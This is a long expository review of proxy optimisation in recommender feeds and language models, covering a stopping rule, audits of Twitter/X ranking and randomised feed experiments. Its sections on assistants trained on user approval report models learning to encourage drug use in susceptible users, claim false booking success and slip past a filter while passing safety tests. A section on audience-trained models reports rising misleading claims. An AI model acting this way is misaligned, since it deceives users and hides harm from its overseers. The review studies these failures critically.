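The proxy's rate of increase halves at that point, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on such slowdowns. The designer specifies the largest angle θ that might separate the proxy from the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its highest possible rate. In the feed the angle is 60°, whose sine is 0.87, so the rule stops the optimiser when the dull videos run out and the goal is at 12. If the designer knew that the angle was less than 30°, the optimiser could safely continue. The designer can therefore use the proxy's curve to decide when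 to stop only if they already know roughly how wrong the proxy might be.

In their tests, the rule prevented every fall. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. It gives up this much because it protects against every goal within the chosen angle. For example, a viewer who likes useful videos even less than dull ones could also have a goal 60° from the proxy, and she would have been better off if the optimiser had carried on. In the four fifths of cases where the goal would never have fallen, stopping early could only lose reward or make no difference. The rule suits problems where a fall would be very harmful.

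### Assistants trained on users' approval

Chat companies can also train on feedback from their users, such as a thumbs up, which is free and plentiful, like clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what an assistant learns when some users approve of replies that harm them. Here the goal is the users' welfare and the proxy is their approval.

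They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on four kinds of conversation with simulated users. The same model also played most of the users.

| Conversation | What earns approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
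| Advice on a first harmful step, such as smoking | The user takes the step and enjoys it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training, and the behaviour became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, did the same.

In these first runs every user rewarded harmful replies, which is implausible for people seeking therapy, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of such users, in steps, to 2%. Each conversation began with background about the user, for instance that she was easily convinced or that she made her own decisions. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible 2% and to give everyone else suitable advice. It did so even when the background did not say outright that a user was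 gullible.

Such a small minority can matter because the assistant can tell users apart. If everyone got the same reply, encouraging drug use would please 2 users in 100 and put off the other 98. When replies differ from user to user, the assistant can please the 2 without putting off the rest. A personalised feed can do the same, and the harm would hardly show up in measures of average satisfaction. Standard tests of toxicity and of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change in the retrained assistants. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model.

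Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither worked well. They first mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-like talk but improved the assistant's scores on standard tests, so the assistant looked safer than it was. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of retraining. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was best in every setting. In therapy-like talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the assistant still learned to give them from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

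These results show what an assistant can learn from approval, but not how often that happens in practice. No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They describe the users in the harmful-advice task as unrealistic. The question became a practical one in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a setting closer to that of creators competing for attention on a feed. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. In one training method the model learned to imitate the winning version, and in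 the other it also learned to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked messages against the source material for false or misleading claims.

The next table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% means that the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | False or misleading before | After |
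|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False or misleading messages became more common in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which became both more engaging and more accurate. Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts also increased for both models.

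The percentages in the paper's abstract make the changes sound larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" refers to a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, or about three more in every hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. The election figures come from different models.

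The falsehoods also may not have helped the messages win. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80, which El and Zou count as disinformation. That difference would be unlikely to affect which post a reader chose. Retraining a model on its own writing may make it more careless with facts regardless of what the audience prefers, and the comparison with an untrained model cannot rule this out. A better comparison would be with a model trained on versions picked at random.

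El and Zou checked one result with real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, and in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) participants said the trained Llama model's version would make them more likely to buy. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in the proxy does not seem to be specific to the simulated audience. El and Zou did not repeat the check for campaign statements or social media posts.

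Both the simulated shoppers and these participants judged a message without experiencing its consequences. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer would open the parcel and could return the case or leave a bad review, which would give the seller some reason to be accurate. Someone who reads a false death toll in a feed will probably never find out it was false, so there is much less of this protection on social media than in sales.

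## Audits that ask users about what the ranker chose

In one kind of audit of a real feed, researchers collect the posts that the platform's ranker picked for a user and the posts she would have seen without it, then ask her what each post was worth to her. The goal here is her considered satisfaction, as far as her answers capture it.

### Ten ranked tweets and ten recent ones

Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter this way in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They paid 806 American users to install a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline. At the same time, they fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, about two of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines. Participants then rated all the tweets, with the two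 timelines shuffled together. More than half took part more than once, which produced 1,730 sets of ratings. Immorlica and colleagues used these data to test their model of clickbait.

For each tweet, participants judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The raw averages below come from the supplement to the preprint *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

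| Measure | Chronological | Ranked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 SD |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 SD |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 SD |
| Share of tweets hostile to the opposing political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 SD |
| Wants tweets like it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 SD |
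| Wants tweets like it, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 SD |

The standard deviation (SD) here measures how much participants' averages differed in the chronological timeline, so an effect can look large in SDs and still be modest on the original scale. The ranked tweets seemed about a fifth of a point angrier on a five-point scale, and about three more in every hundred were hostile to the other side. They also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD), though randomised experiments would be needed to test whether such feelings last. Results were similar when GPT-4 labelled the authors' emotions and hostility, so readers' own politics probably did not produce the pattern.

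Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, even though the ranked timeline was angrier and more hostile. The difference is equivalent to about one tweet in 43 moving from "indifferent" to "yes". It still counts against the claim that people dislike what engagement ranking shows them.

Politics was the exception, with the ranked tweets scoring lower by an average of about one-fifteenth of a step on the scale. Since the ranked tweets scored higher overall, the ranker must have chosen non-political tweets that people wanted more. Engagement seems to have been a tolerable proxy for satisfaction on most subjects but a poor one on politics.

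The audit measured satisfaction at two levels of optimisation pressure, one with no engagement ranking and one with as much as Twitter applied that month. Satisfaction with tweets overall was slightly higher with Twitter's ranking, but it may have peaked at a level between the two. Satisfaction with political tweets was lower, which suggests that Twitter had optimised too much for engagement. However, the ranker could also pick tweets by people the user did not follow, so the lower satisfaction may partly reflect a dislike of strangers' politics.

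### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each participant from the nearly twenty tweets she had rated. They ranked the tweets by her answers, broke ties at random and kept the top ten. The tweets in this timeline were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's.

Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Readers saw less hostility towards their own side but about as much towards their opponents, so a Democrat would see fewer Republicans attacking Democrats and about as many Democrats attacking Republicans. She might well be more satisfied with that feed, but it would do little to help citizens hear each other out. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

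The small pool may explain part of this. Twitter's ranker had picked about half of the tweets in it, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Chance also played a role. The average answer was about 0.5, so people said yes to at least half the tweets, and many of those tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties against hostile tweets instead, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

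Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found more interest in opposing views. They asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design an ideal news feed for one of three invented young people: a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative. The participants chose and ordered items from 15 real Facebook posts. Compared with the same posts sorted by their Facebook engagement, the participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources at the top and about the same mixture of left and right. The participants' order resembled the engagement order less than a random order did.

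The pool was politically balanced by design, which made a mixed feed easy to build. The participants were also choosing what someone else should see, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted for themselves. A person can think that young voters should read both sides and still say she doesn't want to see a particular tweet from her opponents. Both answers are stated preferences, so a company that ranks by stated preferences still has to decide which question to ask.

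These interviews cannot show how often people engage with news they do not want. In a preliminary survey, each person had one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap when someone engaged with a low-quality type of post but gave that type one coin or none, and they excluded the four people who showed no gap. The criterion is easy to meet, because anyone who divides ten coins among eight posts must give at least three of them one coin or none.

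### Nineteen values on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users what they care about in general, rather than asking about individual posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, from a standard psychological theory. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in posts.

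A browser extension collected each user's Following feed, which contains posts from accounts the user has chosen, and For You feed, which X ranks. Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from followed accounts, so dislike of strangers' posts cannot explain their results. A post's chance of reaching For You rose most if it was about tradition, following rules or the security of society, and fell if it was about caring or dependability.

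The table shows how strongly users' own ranking of the 19 values correlates with several other rankings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | About 0.30 | About 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
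| Values that users thought it amplified | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Values in posts that users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Across all users, the correlation between their own values and the amplified values was weak, at −0.15. If two rankings of 19 values are unrelated, a value's positions in them typically differ by 7.7 places. The typical difference was 6.5 places for followed accounts and 8.3 for amplified values. So people follow accounts that suit their values somewhat, and X's ranking then favours posts that suit them slightly less well than chance. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a related experiment in which users configured feeds around their chosen values. The order of posts in these feeds was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement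 feeds.

The replication again found a difference between the parties and a negative figure for Democrats, but the figure for Republicans changed from slightly negative to slightly positive. The evidence that X's ranking fits Democrats' values poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fits everyone's poorly.

Epstein and colleagues also appear to have estimated a single list of amplified values for all users and compared each person's values with it. If so, the negative correlation for Democrats shows that the values X amplifies on average suit them poorly, but not that X gives each Democrat a feed that favours values opposed to her own, which would be a more serious failure of personalisation.

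People may also be satisfied with a feed that doesn't match their values. Someone who cares most about kindness may still want to read about crime in her street. Milli and colleagues found that people slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall. The later audit doesn't contradict this, because Epstein and colleagues did not ask participants whether they wanted the posts. The partisan difference suggests caution about the earlier audit, in which 56% of participants were Democrats and 14% were Republicans, compared with 43% and 22% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. If the ranking also served Republicans better in 2023, this sample would exaggerate the average user's dissatisfaction with political tweets.

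### From an angry reply to a changed feed

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain why X's ranking departs from users' values. The following example shows how this could happen, using invented probabilities and the weights that Twitter published in 2023.

1. A user follows a journalist who shares a politician's statement. She finds it offensive and replies to say so.
2. The ranker's model learns from the reply without knowing that she was angry. It now predicts a 2% chance that she will reply to similar posts, up from 1%.
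3. The ranking formula multiplies that prediction by 13.5, which adds 0.135 to the score of each such post. With a weight of 0.5 for a like, a post she agrees with would need a like probability 27 percentage points higher to gain as much.
4. More offensive statements reach the top of her feed, she replies to some of them, and the prediction rises again.

Replies made up only 6.8% of the actions that Epstein and colleagues recorded. The rest were likes and reposts, which fitted users' values well. Even so, replies would contribute between half and two thirds of the total points from such a mixture under the 2023 weights, and between about a quarter and two fifths under the August 2026 weights.

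Replies fit poorly with the rule of thumb from Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that actions that take more effort deserve more weight. A reply takes more effort than a like, but it matched users' values less well. The effort shows that a post mattered to the user, but she may wish she hadn't seen it.

The evidence for the first step is thin. Epstein and colleagues' labelled engagement data covered 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the comparison between Democrats and Republicans is based on about 65 replies. The researchers describe their findings as consistent with the loop, which they say needs a causal test with more data.

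Popularity could also produce the partisan difference. Across X, the posts that attracted the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A ranker that favoured popular posts would suit Democrats less well even if they never replied in anger. To separate the two explanations, X could remove the reply term for a random half of users and see whether the values in their feeds changed.

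X may have run something close to that test. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the study in a post reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that reply predictions had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger. He said that in July the company had multiplied reply predictions by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. If he is right, the later steps of the loop did occur, and the remedy was to give likely conversations with friends more weight than likely arguments with strangers. But he was defending a product he had run, and his post gave no data and did not define ragebait.

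Some accounts of the research overstated its results. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* reported that people engage more with posts they object to than with posts they agree with. In the paper, most of the engagement was likes and reposts of posts that matched users' values. A mismatch appeared only in replies, which were a small share of the engagement, and only among Democrats.

### News quality with and without a ranker

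If engagement and value diverge even without a ranker, ranking cannot be the whole cause. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, tested this with nearly 11 million posts that linked to news sites. The posts, most of them from January 2024, came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. The goal in this study is society's interest in reliable news, measured by a reliability score for each news site that combines the ratings of fact-checkers, journalists and academics.

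Mosleh and colleagues compared each person's posts only with that person's other posts, because people who share unreliable news may also have more followers or write livelier posts. On all seven platforms, links to less reliable sites received more likes and reshares. On average, a person's links to the least reliable sites received about 7% more engagement than their links to the most reliable ones.

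The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Readers therefore seem to engage a little more with unreliable news even when no algorithm promotes it. John and colleagues would call this an open failure, since no optimisation caused it. Rankers may still be partly to blame, because a ranker that rewards engagement can spread such posts further. On X, though, where Mosleh and colleagues could also count views, low quality was only a fifth as strongly linked to views as to engagement. Something, perhaps the ranking itself, kept views from rising in proportion to engagement.

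Reliable news still received far more engagement in total because people shared much more of it. The 7% difference came mostly from weak engagement with a few well-known outlets, including the *New York Times* and Reuters, and less from unusually strong engagement with unreliable sites. Mosleh and colleagues found that paywalls did not explain the pattern. The study is observational, so the difference may come from the kinds of story people share from each type of site rather than from the sites' reliability.

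In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), 243 users of X spent one week with only the ranked feed and another with only the chronological one, in random order. The ranked feed contained less news, but the news was of higher quality and engagement was higher. The researchers had not expected this, and they found little evidence that the ranking amplified political content or hate speech. The result is compatible with the 7% difference, because a small penalty per post does not determine what a ranker will show. The ranker also chooses among authors, and popular authors may link to better sources. But the result conflicts with the view that any feed ranked by engagement fills up with low-quality news.

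### Should behaviour or answers count?

Defenders of engagement ranking can accept most of these figures and still deny that they reveal a failure. A survey answer commits people to nothing, so they can describe the reader they would like to be. Someone who asks for long reports on housing policy but spends her time watching celebrities argue has shown which she prefers. For this reason, economists have usually trusted what people choose over what they say. Milli and colleagues note that, in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Users could also switch to the chronological timeline. On this view, the 0.18 SD by which people marked down ranked political tweets mostly measures how they want to appear.

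Participants probably gave some answers because they made them look good, which would explain part of the gap, but the audit's results on political tweets don't fit this explanation well. Participants who wanted to look fair-minded should have rejected tweets that attacked their opponents, yet such tweets were as common in the timeline built from their answers as in Twitter's. Participants were apparently willing to give unflattering answers, at least about politics.

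Another problem is that people's choices conflict with one another. Epstein and colleagues found that follows, likes and reposts agreed with users' stated values, but Democrats' replies did not. Even if behaviour reveals what people want, someone still has to decide which behaviour to count. Measuring time spent on a site does not solve this problem. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user can watch ten videos on each of two feeds and get very different amounts of value from them.

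*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment in which some participants received recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and others received recommendations based on what they wanted to want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But the second kind made them feel that they were better off and that their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

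The result partly supports the defence, since enjoyment has value and people enjoyed the ideal recommendations less. But a company that looked only at clicks would have picked the recommendations that people were less inclined to come back for. The experiment would answer the defence more fully if participants had paid with their own money and returned over several months, because saying they would do so is itself a survey answer.

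Non-political tweets provide the strongest case for defenders of engagement ranking. The timeline that got more engagement on these tweets was also the one users said they preferred, so a company that followed clicks would have made its users slightly more satisfied. The two measures conflicted on political tweets, and neither is obviously always right. A user may hate a report of a war and still think she ought to see it, so her answer will depend on whether she takes the question to be about pleasure or duty.

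### A baseline that the ranker has already shaped

Both audits of what X amplifies use posts from followed accounts as the baseline, but people discover many of the accounts they follow in the ranked feed. Writers also learn which posts the ranker promotes and write more like them, and those posts also appear in the chronological feed. The comparison therefore leaves out any effect ranking has already had on what people post and whom they follow.

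The audit could miss a large part of ranking's effect. On the anger scale, the chronological tweets averaged 0.35 and the ranked ones 0.55. Suppose that without any engagement ranking, people would have followed calmer accounts and written calmer tweets, with an average of 0.25. Ranking would then have raised anger by 0.30, and the audit would have detected only 0.20 of it. The audit could also overstate the effect. If people had unfollowed angry accounts they met in the ranked feed, the chronological feed would be calmer than it would have been without ranking.

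Asking the same people again a year later would show whether the gap between engagement and satisfaction was growing, but it would not remove this problem. Neither audit asked again, and X has since rebuilt its ranker, so the audits' figures describe a system that no longer exists. To learn what ranking does over time, researchers have to change the feeds of randomly chosen people and keep them changed for weeks or months.

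## Randomised experiments on feeds and on use

During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Facebook and Instagram to move randomly chosen volunteers from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months, and compared them with volunteers who kept the ranked feed (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Other researchers have hidden a single kind of post from people, or paid them to use social media less. Which goal is at stake depends on the outcome measured. Time spent matters mainly to the company and wellbeing to the user, while society has an interest in reliable news and less hostility between parties.

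### Chronological feeds

Cunningham and colleagues report that people with the chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. They also saw more political content on both platforms, and a larger share of what they saw came from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other.

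Facebook's ranker used quality scores as well as predicted engagement, so the rise in untrustworthy content under chronological order doesn't show that ranking by engagement alone would reduce such content. To isolate the effect of engagement, researchers would need a third group whose feed used predicted engagement without quality scores.

Twitter ran a much longer comparison by keeping some accounts on the old timeline when it introduced ranking in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes the experiment, which covered 5% of all accounts. A fifth of these had a timeline with only tweets and retweets from accounts they followed, newest first. Cunningham and colleagues report that users in this holdout saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked timeline. Some of that gap may arise because a chronological timeline runs out once a user has caught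 up with the accounts she follows.

Short tests can miss most of an effect like this. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had dropped by only 3% after ten days on a partly chronological feed, but was still falling when the test ended.

People use chronological feeds less, so they don't necessarily see more bad posts there, even if such posts make up a larger share of the feed. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, studied tweets that contained insults or targeted cursing but broke no rules. These tweets made up a slightly smaller share of the ranked timeline than of the chronological one, but users with the ranked timeline saw more of them in total because they saw more tweets of every kind. The next table uses figures from Cunningham and colleagues for the three platforms. The last column is the product of the other two changes, assuming that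 people on Facebook and Instagram see the same number of posts per minute on either feed.

| Chronological feed compared with ranked feed | Share of bad posts | Amount of use | Total bad posts seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (untrustworthy sources) | +70% | −20% | +36% |
| Instagram (untrustworthy sources) | +20% | −10% | +8% |
| Twitter (marginally abusive tweets) | +8% | −38% | −33% |

Ranking on Twitter slightly reduced the share of abusive tweets in people's feeds, but people saw about 50% more abuse in total because they saw more tweets. An audit that compares ten ranked tweets with ten recent ones would miss this increase because it holds the number of tweets constant.

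### Turning X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people lose a ranked feed they already have. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active X users in the United States, 76% of whom were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

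The table gives effects in standard deviations. Each column compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policies and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
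| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |

People who gained the ranked feed gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The reported figures are consistent with a liberal shift of at most about 0.03 SD among people who lost the feed, whereas a full reversal would have been about 0.12 SD. For engagement, however, the effects of gaining and losing the feed could well be equal and opposite.

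Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Users who switched the other way kept following the same accounts, so the political content they saw changed less. This is direct evidence that audits of X miss part of ranking's effect when they use followed accounts as their baseline.

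It could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect, since their volunteers had been using ranked feeds before the experiment. People who leave a platform altogether also stop seeing the accounts they followed there, and Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised.

Another possible reason for the asymmetry is that the two columns describe different people. The first covers about 1,200 users who had been on the chronological feed, which most of them must have chosen, since X shows the ranked feed by default. They were slightly older and better educated, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but such users may also care more about controlling what they see, which the researchers did not measure. The researchers also had to rely on most participants' word about which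 feed they had used, whereas in the study behind *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, software blocked the other timeline.

The experiment shows how X's ranking affected people's views, but not why it favoured conservative posts. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one, so the ranking clearly favoured popular posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the political shift was a by-product. He says X amplified whatever was engaging, which happened to be conservative in that country and year. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the preferences of a platform's owner as an influence. Only an experiment that varied the ranking formula could separate the two explanations.

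If Quattrociocchi is right, the shift shows how optimising a proxy can change something the proxy leaves out. A formula that counts likes and replies has no term for a user's views on Ukraine, so nothing in it stops the optimiser from changing them. Whether the shift was harmful is a political question. A conservative might welcome it, and the participants did not say whether they minded.

The result is less ambiguous for the user's own goal. Gaining the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 SD but did not detectably improve wellbeing. The margin of error includes an improvement of up to about 0.04 SD and a decline of up to about 0.10 SD. This doesn't show that the extra use was worthless, because a good evening's entertainment may be worth having even if it doesn't improve someone's life satisfaction two months later.

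### Hiding toxic posts

Swapping one feed for another changes hundreds of things at once. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, changed only one. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. After two weeks in which it only recorded what people did, the extension began to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random half of them, and continued for six weeks. It gave each text a toxicity score that estimates the share of human raters who would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. It hid anything above 0.3, which amounted to about 7% of what the platforms tried to show. (A summary that one of the researchers wrote for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's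 Stigler Center, gives the threshold as 0.2.)

The participants did not know what the extension was for, and other posts filled the gaps before most people could have noticed them. People stayed for less time once the toxic posts were gone, though a definition of toxicity that mentions leaving discussions might lead one to expect the opposite.

| Outcome | Change per day | Change relative to the average |
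|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9% |
| Time on YouTube | −0.6 minutes | −7% |
| Time on Twitter | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −1% |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Advertisements seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
| Time on 38 other sites | +1.8 minutes | +22% |

Hiding toxic posts reduced an index of all the engagement measures by 0.054 SD. The effect is small, but a company that tested such a filter would see its engagement and advertising figures fall and might well decide against it. People spent about four fifths of the time they saved on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. The company would therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors, and it would get no credit for any improvement in what those users write elsewhere.

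Hiding 7% of a feed may reduce engagement whatever the hidden posts contain, because the ranker had selected them to be engaging. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that an earlier experiment cut people's exposure to like-minded content on Facebook without reducing the time they spent there. A third group, for whom the extension hid the same number of posts at random, would have been a more convincing check.

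However, they also ran a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw a few posts, and some saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so took time and earned them nothing. This supports the idea that toxicity itself attracts attention. The researchers think it arouses curiosity.

The survey also asked people how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts in a later task, to measure what the posts were worth to them. People seemed to ask for more if they had seen a hateful post, which suggests that it made them worse off, though the evidence was weak. A post that was profane but not hateful made no difference to the amount, and people found it more entertaining than a clean version. Toxic posts can therefore raise engagement whether or not they make the reader worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and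 colleagues concluded in the abstract of the January 2025 version that engagement and welfare "are not necessarily aligned". They had dropped that phrase from the abstract by May 2026, and the result on welfare is best treated as tentative.

Epstein and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which an angry reply leads the ranker to show more posts like the one that provoked it. The field experiment bears on this proposal because people who could no longer see toxic posts could not reply to them, so the ranker should gradually have offered them fewer. But after six weeks, the posts that the platforms selected for them were as toxic as those offered to everyone else. Either the loop is weaker or slower than they proposed, or participants kept the loop going on their phones, which accounted for about two fifths of their time on Twitter and where the extension did not work.

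### Does coming back show that a feed is worth using?

Defenders of engagement ranking can concede that clicks are a poor guide to value, because a click takes a moment and may express only curiosity. They can appeal to retention instead. A user who opens an app every day for years has had thousands of chances to stop, most of them when no video was in front of her. Ranked feeds bring users back, the argument goes, so the feeds must be worth something to those users.

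The facts behind this defence are solid. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users kept on chronological feeds visited less often, and that the difference lasted for months or years. Most people who can leave the ranked feed don't. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that 1% to 10% of users had opted out, although the ranked feed was the default and few people change any setting. Milli and colleagues found that users slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's ranker picked.

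People may return to a platform without being better off, for example because they lack self-control. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in a 2022 study of digital addiction. They paid some people to spend less time on social media and gave others a tool for limiting their own future use. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, paying $2.50 for every hour saved cut use by 56 minutes a day.

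Anyone who gives up an hour for $2.50 values that hour at less than $2.50, even if we judge only by what she does. The least valuable hour of the day was therefore worth very little to many of these people. The first ten minutes could still be worth a great deal, so the result is better evidence about heavy use than about having the app at all.

Social media use also stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that part of it had been habit. People who could set limits for themselves used social media substantially less, although nobody paid them to. They would have had no reason to restrict themselves if they had already been using it as much as they wanted. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

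Unlike the user in the two-selves model, the participants were only partly aware of their own weakness, so retention may reflect their mistakes as well as their enjoyment. The 31% is a model's estimate of how much use would fall if people had perfect self-control, and they do not necessarily regret every minute of that use.

People also return to a platform because other people use it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then asked about a case where the other students at their university would leave too. A random draw could put their answers into effect, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

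| Average user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Must receive, to leave while others stay | $59 | $47 |
| Would pay, for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

The usual way of valuing a product uses only the first row, which puts TikTok's value to its average user at $59 a month. The second row implies that the same user would be better off if TikTok disappeared from campus. Both can be true if much of the $59 is compensation for being the only one who misses the jokes, invitations and gossip. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap. No individual can escape it by leaving, so retention will be very high among users caught in it.

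The students' answers might not hold for older users, or for people who use a platform mainly to follow strangers. Four weeks without an app that nobody else is using may also sound like a pleasant experiment, while a permanent ban would not. Still, real money was at stake, so it is harder to dismiss the answers as attempts to look good.

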